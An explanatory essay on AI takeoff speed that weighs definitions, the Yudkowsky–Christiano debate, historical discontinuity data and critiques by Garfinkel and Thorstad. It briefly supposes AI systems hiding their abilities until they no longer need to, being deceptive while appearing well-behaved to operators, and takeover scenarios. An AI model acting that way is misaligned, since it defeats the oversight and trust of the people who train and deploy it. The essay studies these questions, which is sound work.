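# How Much Evidence There Is About AI Takeoff Speed, and Whether Strategy Should Rest on It

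## What takeoff speed means and why plans came to depend on it

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how fast that transition happens. The term is used mainly by researchers who study how advanced AI could go badly wrong, and they have disagreed about the speed for well over a decade. Some expect the transition to take weeks or months, while others expect it to take years, with AI reshaping the economy along the way. Many people outside this field don't expect a takeoff at all.

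Takeoff speed is separate from "timelines", the usual word for how long it will take to reach human-level AI. A person can expect human-level AI soon and only gradual change for a long time afterward. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who do not worry much about extreme risks from AI think artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people across most tasks) is a few years off but will then take a very long time to transform the world.

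Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that improve AI. Better systems do better research, which produces better systems, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. People who expect a slow takeoff usually accept that this loop exists, but disagree about how strong it is and how much of the physical economy it must include before it reaches full strength.

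### Measures of speed

The oldest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between human-level AI and AI vastly more intelligent than humanity. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord roughly defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. Those definitions are the most convenient, but they are not universal. Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, so a six-month takeoff would be fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom.

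A bigger difficulty is deciding when takeoff starts and ends. Cotra points out that "human-level" and "superintelligent" are both vague, and recent forecasters have tried to replace them with more precise milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, measures from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the group's estimate of that period as 1.5 years, assuming that developers go at full speed. In Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100%. The same course of events could have quite different takeoff lengths under these two definitions.

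The second measure is world output. In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. The order matters because it indicates whether the world will already have become very strange by the time the most powerful systems arrive.

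A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* offers a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output reaches 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so over those four years the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. Even a little growth in human output would make this a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only a third of human output, and the total has grown by about a third in the previous four years. By Christiano's test that is a fast takeoff, although output grows without a jump in both cases.

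The third measure is how many years of progress each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra defines a year of progress by the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced these fields over the last 20 years or so. On the fast view, as Cotra describes it, AI software improves rapidly for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop also needs machines to take over the physical side of making AI, so the acceleration is more gradual, but within years it still produces a world that nobody today would recognise.

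*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same unit when it argues for a century of technological progress in under ten years, an average of more than ten to one. It reasons that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, so total research effort will speed up enormously once the AI share rivals the human share. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. That ratio can't be compared directly with Cotra's, because it concerns AI research at one company and hers concerns physical technology across the world.

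The same events can easily count as slow by one of these measures and fast by another. An acceleration confined to software might last three years, which is slow by the calendar, but leave world output almost unchanged until near the end, which is fast by Christiano's test. The vocabulary adds to the confusion because people often say "slow" when they mean smooth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time, because AI contributes to AI development throughout instead of only at the end. A commenter on that post observes that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Thomas Larsen would like debates about AI safety to rely much less on the words "fast" and "slow" takeoff because the concepts are so unclear.

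Clearer terms would help, but they would probably resolve only part of the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) concluded that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement among AGI forecasts. Even with the same definitions and data, colleagues with similar training still come to very different conclusions.

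### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

One confusion goes deeper than the choice of units. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two hypotheses that people had tended to run together. Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that AI systems will remain mostly inconsequential until a sudden jump produces extremely capable ones. Explosive aftermath is the hypothesis that, once the first highly capable system exists, AI will improve extremely rapidly to superintelligence. The online reference Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* glosses the distinction as a discontinuity *to* AGI as against a discontinuity *from* it, and notes that when people say "hard takeoff" it is often unclear which they have in mind. (A discontinuity, in this literature, is a jump worth many years of earlier progress made in one step.)

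"Takeoff speed" can refer to how suddenly AI reaches human level or to how quickly it improves afterward, so people who seem to disagree about it may both be right. Suppose an economist says takeoff will be slow because AI will already be doing a large share of the world's office work, and generating revenue to match, before any system equals people across the board. An engineer says it will be fast because, once AI can do all the work of an AI laboratory, it will leave people far behind within six months. If both are right, there would be years of warning followed by very little time to react. A government that had listened only to the economist might expect to have years to respond in that second stage, when it would have only months.

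Christiano's slow takeoff roughly fits this pattern, since his test assumes that a one-year doubling eventually comes. So although there is now a good deal of evidence for gradual progress up to human-level AI, we can't infer much from it alone about what happens afterwards. This makes it hard to judge who was right in much of the older argument about takeoff.

### What people took each speed to imply

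Takeoff speed seemed to affect three practical matters: how much warning people get, who does most of the safety work, and whether a single company or state can pull ahead of the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as leaving time to test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board, while a fast one gives little warning. Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that under fast takeoff the risk never looks much more obvious than it already did, so the people who were worried beforehand will do most of the alignment research. Under slow takeoff, many of the problems appear first in weaker systems and companies assign large numbers of their own people to them, so someone who is worried today should look for work those companies will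 neglect. A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up, which makes such a lead harder to gain.

People have tied that last possibility to different hypotheses. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* holds that one party would arguably need a large discontinuity to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on all the others, so the importance of planning for that outcome depends on how likely such a jump is. Cotra describes a way the same danger could arise without AGI emerging suddenly. If progress after AGI is rapid enough, a six-month lead in AI could turn into a lead of centuries in weapons. Gradual progress would not guarantee early warning either, because a given system could be too weak to show the problem that matters, or already capable enough to hide it.

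### How resources came to rest on the question

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended that safety researchers generally concentrate on fast takeoff. They thought a slow takeoff might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before it, since society at large would see the problem coming. An extra hour of work today would add little to that total, but it would add much more in a fast takeoff, where few others would have had time to help. They judged that the field had already accepted this point.

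This argument requires fairly modest evidence, because it can hold even if fast takeoff is unlikely. Suppose an hour of work has ten times the leverage under fast takeoff, meaning that it changes the outcome ten times as much if takeoff is fast as it would if takeoff were slow. Then work aimed at fast takeoff is the better bet if the probability of fast takeoff exceeds one in eleven, about 9%.

Other work depended more heavily on the claim itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, was the best-known source of arguments for fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated at length. In 2020 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah remarked that those arguments seemed particularly important, "given that a substantial fraction of all resources going into AI safety" seemed to depend on them. He said this in passing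 in an online discussion, without any accounting to support it, and allowed that MIRI might think its approach the best one even under slow takeoff. His remark is therefore weak evidence of how much of the field's effort depended on fast takeoff. It is better evidence that a well-placed participant, who found fast takeoff hard even to picture coherently, thought a sizeable part of that effort seemed to rest on arguments he found unconvincing.

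The same discussion included an opposite hypothetical case, in which a company relies on progress being gradual. The company has built a far larger model than any before it, and MIRI warns that the model may already be deceptive and dangerous. The company replies that discontinuities are unlikely and that earlier systems gave no such warning signs, and it releases the model. Shah thought this was quite likely to happen and expected to make similar arguments himself, though he would have based them on extrapolating trends rather than on "slow takeoff" as such. So a belief in gradual progress can also lead to a large commitment, and the evidence for it needs examining just as much.

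By late 2026, the choices at stake included whether to pause AI development, as well as what to research. Zvi reports that after METR's findings, the AI Futures Project urged an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. Christiano, long associated with slow takeoff, now expected very rapid progress very soon and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

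### Two questions

Disputes about takeoff speed often mix a question about evidence with a question about action. The first is how strongly the available arguments, models and measurements support one speed over another. The second is how strong that support has to be before a particular decision is reasonable, and the answer depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that an AI forecast is one input among several, and that two people who accept the same forecast may still choose differently because they have different aims, options, constraints and tolerance for risk.

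The probability of fast takeoff needed to justify a precaution can vary widely, depending on what the precaution costs and how much loss it prevents. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whatever happens and prevents a loss of *L* if takeoff is fast. Leaving risk aversion aside, it is worth taking when the probability of fast takeoff is greater than *C*/*L*. A contingency plan that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if that probability is above 1%. A long halt to development that costs 40 and prevents the same loss needs a probability above 40%. These figures are invented, and real costs and losses are disputed, but on these figures someone who puts fast takeoff at 15% should want the plan and refuse the halt. Someone else who also puts it at 15% but thinks the loss would be ten times larger should want both. These two people disagree about the size of the loss, so more evidence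 about takeoff speed would not settle their disagreement.

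## The view that a good argument can justify confidence before there is data

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that people can know something important about takeoff before there is data from one. On this view, someone who understands how a process works can be confident about its broad course even if every measured trend has been smooth so far. His fullest statement of the case, from 2013, starts from a paragraph that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

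### Good's argument and its missing step

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Good's paragraph and notes that many people have since questioned the word "unquestionably".

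The early steps are hard to dispute because they follow almost directly from the definition. The weak point is the inference from better machines to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, the second adds 5 points, the third 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is as much as 20 points better than the first. Or suppose the gains never shrink but each generation takes ten years to build. Good's premises hold in both cases, but neither looks much like an explosion.

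Yudkowsky wrote about this gap. He focused on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He borrowed the letter *k* from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. If the equivalent number for AI is below 1, self-improvement gradually stops. If it is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy, roughly as the economist Robin Hanson expected when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. If it is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest its gains quickly, the first system to start improving itself gets far ahead of everyone else.

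Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting high returns was human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take natural selection ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a mind apparently doesn't become drastically harder at each step. Evolution also worked without foresight and under roughly constant pressure, whereas an AI could apply each improvement to the search for the next one. He saw no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above human level, and he inferred that a self-improving AI would either stall early or grow very rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

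This evidence is real but limited. It comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky called his short version of the comparison incredibly oversimplified. He also thought the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers were almost certainly different. The fossil record counts against the claim that small gains in intelligence always need exponentially more effort, but it does not measure how quickly software could improve software.

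### Why a mechanism might outweigh a trend

Yudkowsky's best illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team withdrew a control rod in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the last stage, Fermi announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again.

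The value of *k* was 1.0006, and growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting those neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the growth that took Fermi's reactor 28 minutes would have taken about a second and a half.

So understanding the mechanism can give better predictions than extrapolating a smooth trend, sometimes much better. But Fermi knew his mechanism well enough to calculate in advance which layer of uranium would bring the reactor to the critical point. Yudkowsky says in the same passage that nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and he warns that he does not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy.

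He made a similar point about Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every year or two. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had extended the trend unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once such minds were doing the engineering. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, and the engineers then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5. Continued this way, computing speed becomes mathematically infinite after 36 months. He thought this showed that faster engineers should beat the old trend, whatever the exact numbers, though he didn't believe it as a forecast.

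Economists call this kind of objection the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that a well-measured relationship between inflation and unemployment had shifted after the US central bank changed its policy, because people adjusted their expectations. Human researchers produced the past trends in computing and AI, and those trends may not hold under a change in who does the research.

Hanson objected that anyone can invent a plausible mechanism. He preferred concepts that had already proved useful where there was plenty of data, and he compared AI with earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as the arrival of farming and of industry. Yudkowsky replied that everyone who reasons this way picks a different comparison. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and an online critic chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which have proved false. The complaint is fair, but people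 also disagree about which mechanism is the obvious one, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He argued that people can at least check a proposed cause against the evidence, while they have no similar way to choose between comparison classes. Astral Codex Ten observes that he kept returning to historical comparisons anyway, especially the one between chimpanzees and humans.

### The claim that decisive evidence comes too late

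Yudkowsky argues that if people who find the theory plausible wait for confirmation, it may not come in time to be useful. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students complete a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people mostly fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

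He expected many signs of advancing AI, but each would be open to dispute and none would serve as a clear alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. MIRI's *October 2017 newsletter* (2017) quoted the essay's central choice between acting even though the evidence is arguable and waiting, which at best means starting too late to help much.

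That essay is about the arrival of human-level AI, but the argument is probably stronger for takeoff. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, the data that would prove it is fast will arrive only during those weeks. A capable AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer needs to. In 2013 Yudkowsky had already listed the warning signs of an imminent intelligence explosion among the things he wanted to know but did not expect to get strong data about.

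Grace (2021), replying to the essay, doubted that people are waiting for a single alarm. She thought they were more likely waiting for evidence to accumulate and discussion to escalate, with a few brave people raising the problem early and risking embarrassment. She granted that this process was not obviously up to the challenge, but she did not think it was hopeless, and she rejected the idea that people must either act before they are convinced or wait to die.

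A second difficulty is that the lateness of evidence is a reason to act while uncertain, not a reason to be certain. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 10% chance can accept everything in the essay and take easy precautions now. The Wright and Fermi stories don't raise that 10% by much, because they show that a lack of visible signs is weak evidence that something is far off, not how fast things will move once it arrives. Yudkowsky needs the argument about mechanism to succeed on its own to justify plans that help only if takeoff is fast.

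### What the theory predicts about earlier AI

A theory can earn trust through correct early predictions, but this one makes few. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky was willing to predict a fast takeoff as Christiano measured it, by world output. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone more or less at once, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's earlier abilities from showing up in the economy. For instance, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when bureaucracy causes most of the delay.

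So the theory does rule out a long period in which AI transforms the economy before the most powerful systems arrive. It implies very little about how much money AI companies will make next year or how fast benchmark scores will rise. Ordinary years therefore fit both views. Astral Codex Ten sums up the positions as steady growth, and steady growth until we suddenly die, and notes that the two look the same until that happens. A four-year doubling of world output would count heavily against Yudkowsky, while equally strong evidence in his favour might appear only during the takeoff.

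Christiano offered to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark in current use. Yudkowsky mostly did not accept these as tests, because he thought nobody knew how such measures relate to the abilities that matter. One example they discussed was a standard score for how well a model predicts text. People can extend the curve to estimate when the score will reach a given value, but no one knows at what value a model becomes able to invent a superweapon. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky could propose a better measure, and that he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky could not propose any. After months, they found one question, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which their forecasts clearly differed.

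Yudkowsky's position is consistent, since a theory can leave some questions open without being wrong. But a theory that has faced few tests gets little support from them, so almost all of the confidence in it has to come from the argument itself. In his 2013 paper, he wrote that he already gave rapid self-improvement a high probability on informal grounds, so a formal model that supported this conclusion would not change his plans. If a trustworthy-looking model contradicted it, he would try to become curious, but he admitted that he would probably expect to find a mistake in the model.

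### Christiano's reply from precedent

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and already matters. Before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly less intelligent one that would already transform the world. He applies the same reasoning to Good's loop. Before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it, so progress will speed up in stages.

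Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of a later system's ideas need not have even 10% of its effect. He could think of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the final one. He compares self-improvement to a reactor, which behaves very differently with *k* at 0.999 than at 1.001, and adds that mediocre self-improvement could come five days before the strong kind instead of five years.

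Much of the dispute was about chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours in design but whose effect on the world is far less than a tenth of ours. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it missed easy improvements, whereas AI companies will be trying hard to make their systems useful and will find such improvements along the way. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees still show that a small change in design can produce far more general ability. Astral Codex Ten thought the chimpanzee comparison should not count for much, and added that Yudkowsky's view is the more specific of the two. It requires a period when better AI hardly helps research, followed by an abrupt leap, although programming assistants were already making AI research a little easier.

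That seems right but incomplete. Christiano's principle is a sensible default, and Yudkowsky would need specific evidence of a gap to overturn it. But the default does not determine how much time passes between the stages, which is what makes a takeoff fast or slow.

Christiano did not treat his own case as conclusive. According to Astral Codex Ten, in 2022 he still put the probability of fast takeoff, by his measure of world output, at about one in three. That is well above the one-in-eleven threshold in the earlier example, so even the best-known advocate of slow takeoff gave fast takeoff a high enough probability to justify a good deal of preparation, if that work really has ten times the leverage. In a simple survey where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky, readers' median answer rose from 5 to 7 after the debate, although the debate had supplied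 mostly arguments and hardly any new data.

### How often technology jumps

Christiano's default is partly a claim about history, so it can be checked. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a measure of performance for each, and worked out the earlier rate of progress. They then expressed each jump in years of progress at that rate. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

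The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least a century of progress, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the previous trend. Across 38 trends, ten events produced large, robust discontinuities, and 12 of the trends (32%) contained at least one. On average, a trend had about one per thousand years. Chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the field's main competition, but the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare AlexNet with.

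Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to explain for anyone who expects a weaker version of a technology to come first. Their gain in energy released per weight of explosive equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. But AI Impacts could not show that they were a clear advance in cost-effectiveness, and its evidence on cost was weak. The same weapon could be an enormous jump by one measure and perhaps no jump by another, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about AI and smooth trend lines.

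The researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a member of the team agreed that the study gives no evidence about how common discontinuities are overall. The commenter also compared the study with the post's own list of technologies. Of the eight that appeared in both, the post marked seven as plausibly big discontinuities, while AI Impacts found jumps in three.

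A low base rate would matter less if AI were special. AI Impacts reviewed the reasons for thinking it is, judged them "uncompelling, but not decisively so", and called the question open. In response to Good's loop, it argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth.

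Even taken at face value, the study bears mainly on whether advanced AI would emerge suddenly, and much less on whether explosive progress would follow. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop that speeds up in many small steps would not strictly be a discontinuity. Ships and bridges don't design their successors, so their history does little to weaken Good's argument.

### What a mechanism alone can establish

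Good's loop, as Yudkowsky develops it, supports two conclusions fairly well. The first is that a fast takeoff is possible, since we know of no law that stops machines from doing AI research or caps their ability just above the human level. The second is that if research drives progress and AI makes research much faster, progress should outpace the trend set by human researchers, unless the remaining problems get harder at about the same rate.

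The argument does not establish the size of the effect. Suppose that each doubling of AI performance takes people 18 months, and that AI then does all the thinking almost instantly while experiments and factories take as long as before. If thinking took up 95% of the 18 months, a doubling would now take about 27 days and ten doublings would take nine months, which would be a fast takeoff. If thinking took up half, the same mechanism would produce a slow takeoff, with ten doublings taking seven and a half years. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would start with the quickest improvements, such as rewriting its own code, and would not wait for new chip factories. He may be right, but people have to measure how far such improvements go.

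He conceded to Hanson that his model made only vague qualitative predictions. He thought the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds, a range that covers both fast and slow takeoff. He also listed the slope of the self-improvement curve near human level as an open question on which policy depends. So in 2013 the leading advocate of fast takeoff was confident that an explosion would come but much less sure how long it would take, which is what someone choosing between plans most needs to know.

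### Whether the danger depends on speed

Yudkowsky's wider case also now relies less on Good's loop. In a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had called an intelligence explosion impossible, MIRI (2017) described recursive self-improvement as only one input into the more general question of how much more powerful a system becomes with more resources and further optimisation. MIRI cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and was far better than any human after three days, without redesigning itself in the way Good had imagined. On this view, proof that automated research soon runs into diminishing returns would rule out one route to very rapid progress but not others.

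The claim that advanced AI would be catastrophic depends even less on speed. In 2013 Yudkowsky thought speed was important because a fast explosion would probably defeat any plan that relied on people reacting to AI and restraining it. By the 2021 exchange he was describing a case in which people do get a warning. An early AI partly understands its situation and avoids actions its operators would object to. Most likely the operators are pleased with its behavior. If they are alarmed instead, they try to align it and fail, and if they then hold back, some other developer goes ahead. The outcome is the same whether the warning comes two hours or five years in advance, unless people could use the extra years to solve alignment or stop the other developer. Yudkowsky doubted that they could, and evidence about takeoff speed would do little to show whether he was right.

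## The view that the evidence is too thin to carry large commitments

People who keep a conclusion but change their reasons for it may have learned something, or they may be protecting a belief they have stopped examining. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, called this justification drift. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he said he had met technical researchers who used to worry mainly about an intelligence explosion and were still worried about AI, but whose arguments no longer depended on one. His own concern had moved from accidents to political instability. He thought such a shift might be perfectly sensible, but that it should prompt people to recheck their reasoning.

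### Garfinkel's missing premises

Garfinkel was speaking to effective altruists, who try to use money and careers to do the most good. Many of them reasoned that they ought to work on AI because the long-run future matters most, technology will change it greatly, and AI will change it more than most technologies. Garfinkel largely accepted these premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Work done now has leverage over the long-run future only if events could go either way, people can tell which way is better, and the result lasts. An Englishman in 1780 who foresaw the Industrial Revolution, for example, could probably have done very little to deliberately improve today's world.

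Garfinkel considered three ways to fill the gap. First, AI might make a devastating war more likely, but hardly anyone had studied whether it would, and even a mid-sized war might not affect the distant future. Second, decisions about AI might become permanent, but few past decisions have lasted even centuries, and people could seldom have predicted which ones would turn out well. Third, an AI accident might ruin civilisation. Takeoff speed matters most to this third possibility, because the standard accident story starts with one system making a massive jump in ability, and he saw no clear reason to expect such jumps.

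A commenter replied that the main difference from 1780, which the comparison leaves out, is a serious chance that an AI accident kills everyone and that safety research could prevent it. That would supply the missing premise, but it assumes the argument about accidents that Garfinkel was questioning. Another commenter pointed out that nobody could have made triangular wheels popular, whereas many different kinds of AI could become powerful, so early choices might make a lasting difference.

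Garfinkel also doubted that anyone had tested the arguments properly. The written case for catastrophic accidents was mostly Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Many AI researchers who heard a summary found it implausible, but almost none had written a point-by-point reply. He didn't expect many to do so, and non-experts with doubts might keep quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. A community also gets no feedback from the long-run future, so it could keep increasing its commitment without ever learning that its reasons were poor. At the time, only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to AI risk, but career advisers were promoting the field and interest in AI had become part of the community's culture.

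Even so, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as areas to work in. He knew of no cause with a decisive argument behind it, and he thought AI was well ahead of most alternatives because there were plausible ways to help and perhaps fewer than a hundred people in the field. He was much more hesitant about recommending substantive government policies. In 2020 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released an interview with him and summarised his position in similar terms. He supported the field's continued expansion, but thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars and many career changes they had helped to motivate. (The interview had been recorded about a year earlier, as he noted in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*.) He recommended the work partly because so few people were doing it, and that reason weakens as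 the field grows.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad later wrote the kind of detailed criticism that Garfinkel had found missing. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he breaks the hypothesis into three claims: self-improving AI agents grow in general intelligence, this growth accelerates, and it continues until it causes a fundamental break in human history, with AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this break a discontinuity, meaning a turning point in history rather than a jump away from a trend.

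This claim requires very rapid growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

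Thorstad gives five grounds for doubt. One, about the burden of proof, is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim is extraordinary in this sense if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific case for it. The other four grounds are about the world, and would matter regardless of who had the burden of proof.

The best documented obstacle to a fast takeoff is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

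These figures show that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to stop a feedback loop. Chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity. If chips had done their own research, so that twice the capacity meant twice the effort, progress would have accelerated even though research was becoming less productive. Researchers would have to measure separately whether AI software gives similar returns.

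Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining, building chip factories and generating power. That seems likely, and it is a serious problem for a model that goes to infinity in 18 months. But if a tenfold limit applied to AI research as a whole, a decade of progress could still take only a year.

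Physical limits also end most periods of rapid growth. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if they take in too much energy. Thorstad's example is world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that one model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. The example shows that a limit exists, but not how far away it is for AI. Even if chips reach their physical limits, people can still write better software for them. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may be close to the best achievable, but does not measure how close.

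The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers growth in intelligence from growth in hardware, but it depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete is now one candidate, although it covers a limited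 range of work.

The same problem affects Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Bostrom's model sets the rate of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant and hyperbolic when it falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom assumed that research effort on chips had been roughly constant, and so took Moore's law as a sign that recalcitrance falls. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteenfold. But that is the rise in effort per doubling, and the last doublings added roughly a million times as many transistors as the first, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. Thorstad's objection therefore works only if intelligence rises much more slowly than chip capacity. That may well be true, but it depends on what people mean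 by intelligence.

Thorstad's case is easier to make against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. That is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since Turing may have had more intelligent contemporaries who could not have designed a computer.

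Thorstad concludes that nobody should currently place substantial confidence in the hypothesis, and also calls it improbable. The paper supports the first judgement well. Calling the hypothesis improbable is reasonable if it means growth that accelerates through several orders of magnitude, but much less secure if it means a takeoff that only compresses ten years of AI progress into one.

The paper also lists what people must explain if they predict catastrophe without the hypothesis: how AI could gain control when others have time to react and compete, how less powerful systems could do so much damage, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a richer and better-informed generation. Yudkowsky's claim that extra years of warning would not help is a partial answer, but it needs its own evidence.

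### Probabilities as a basis for public policy

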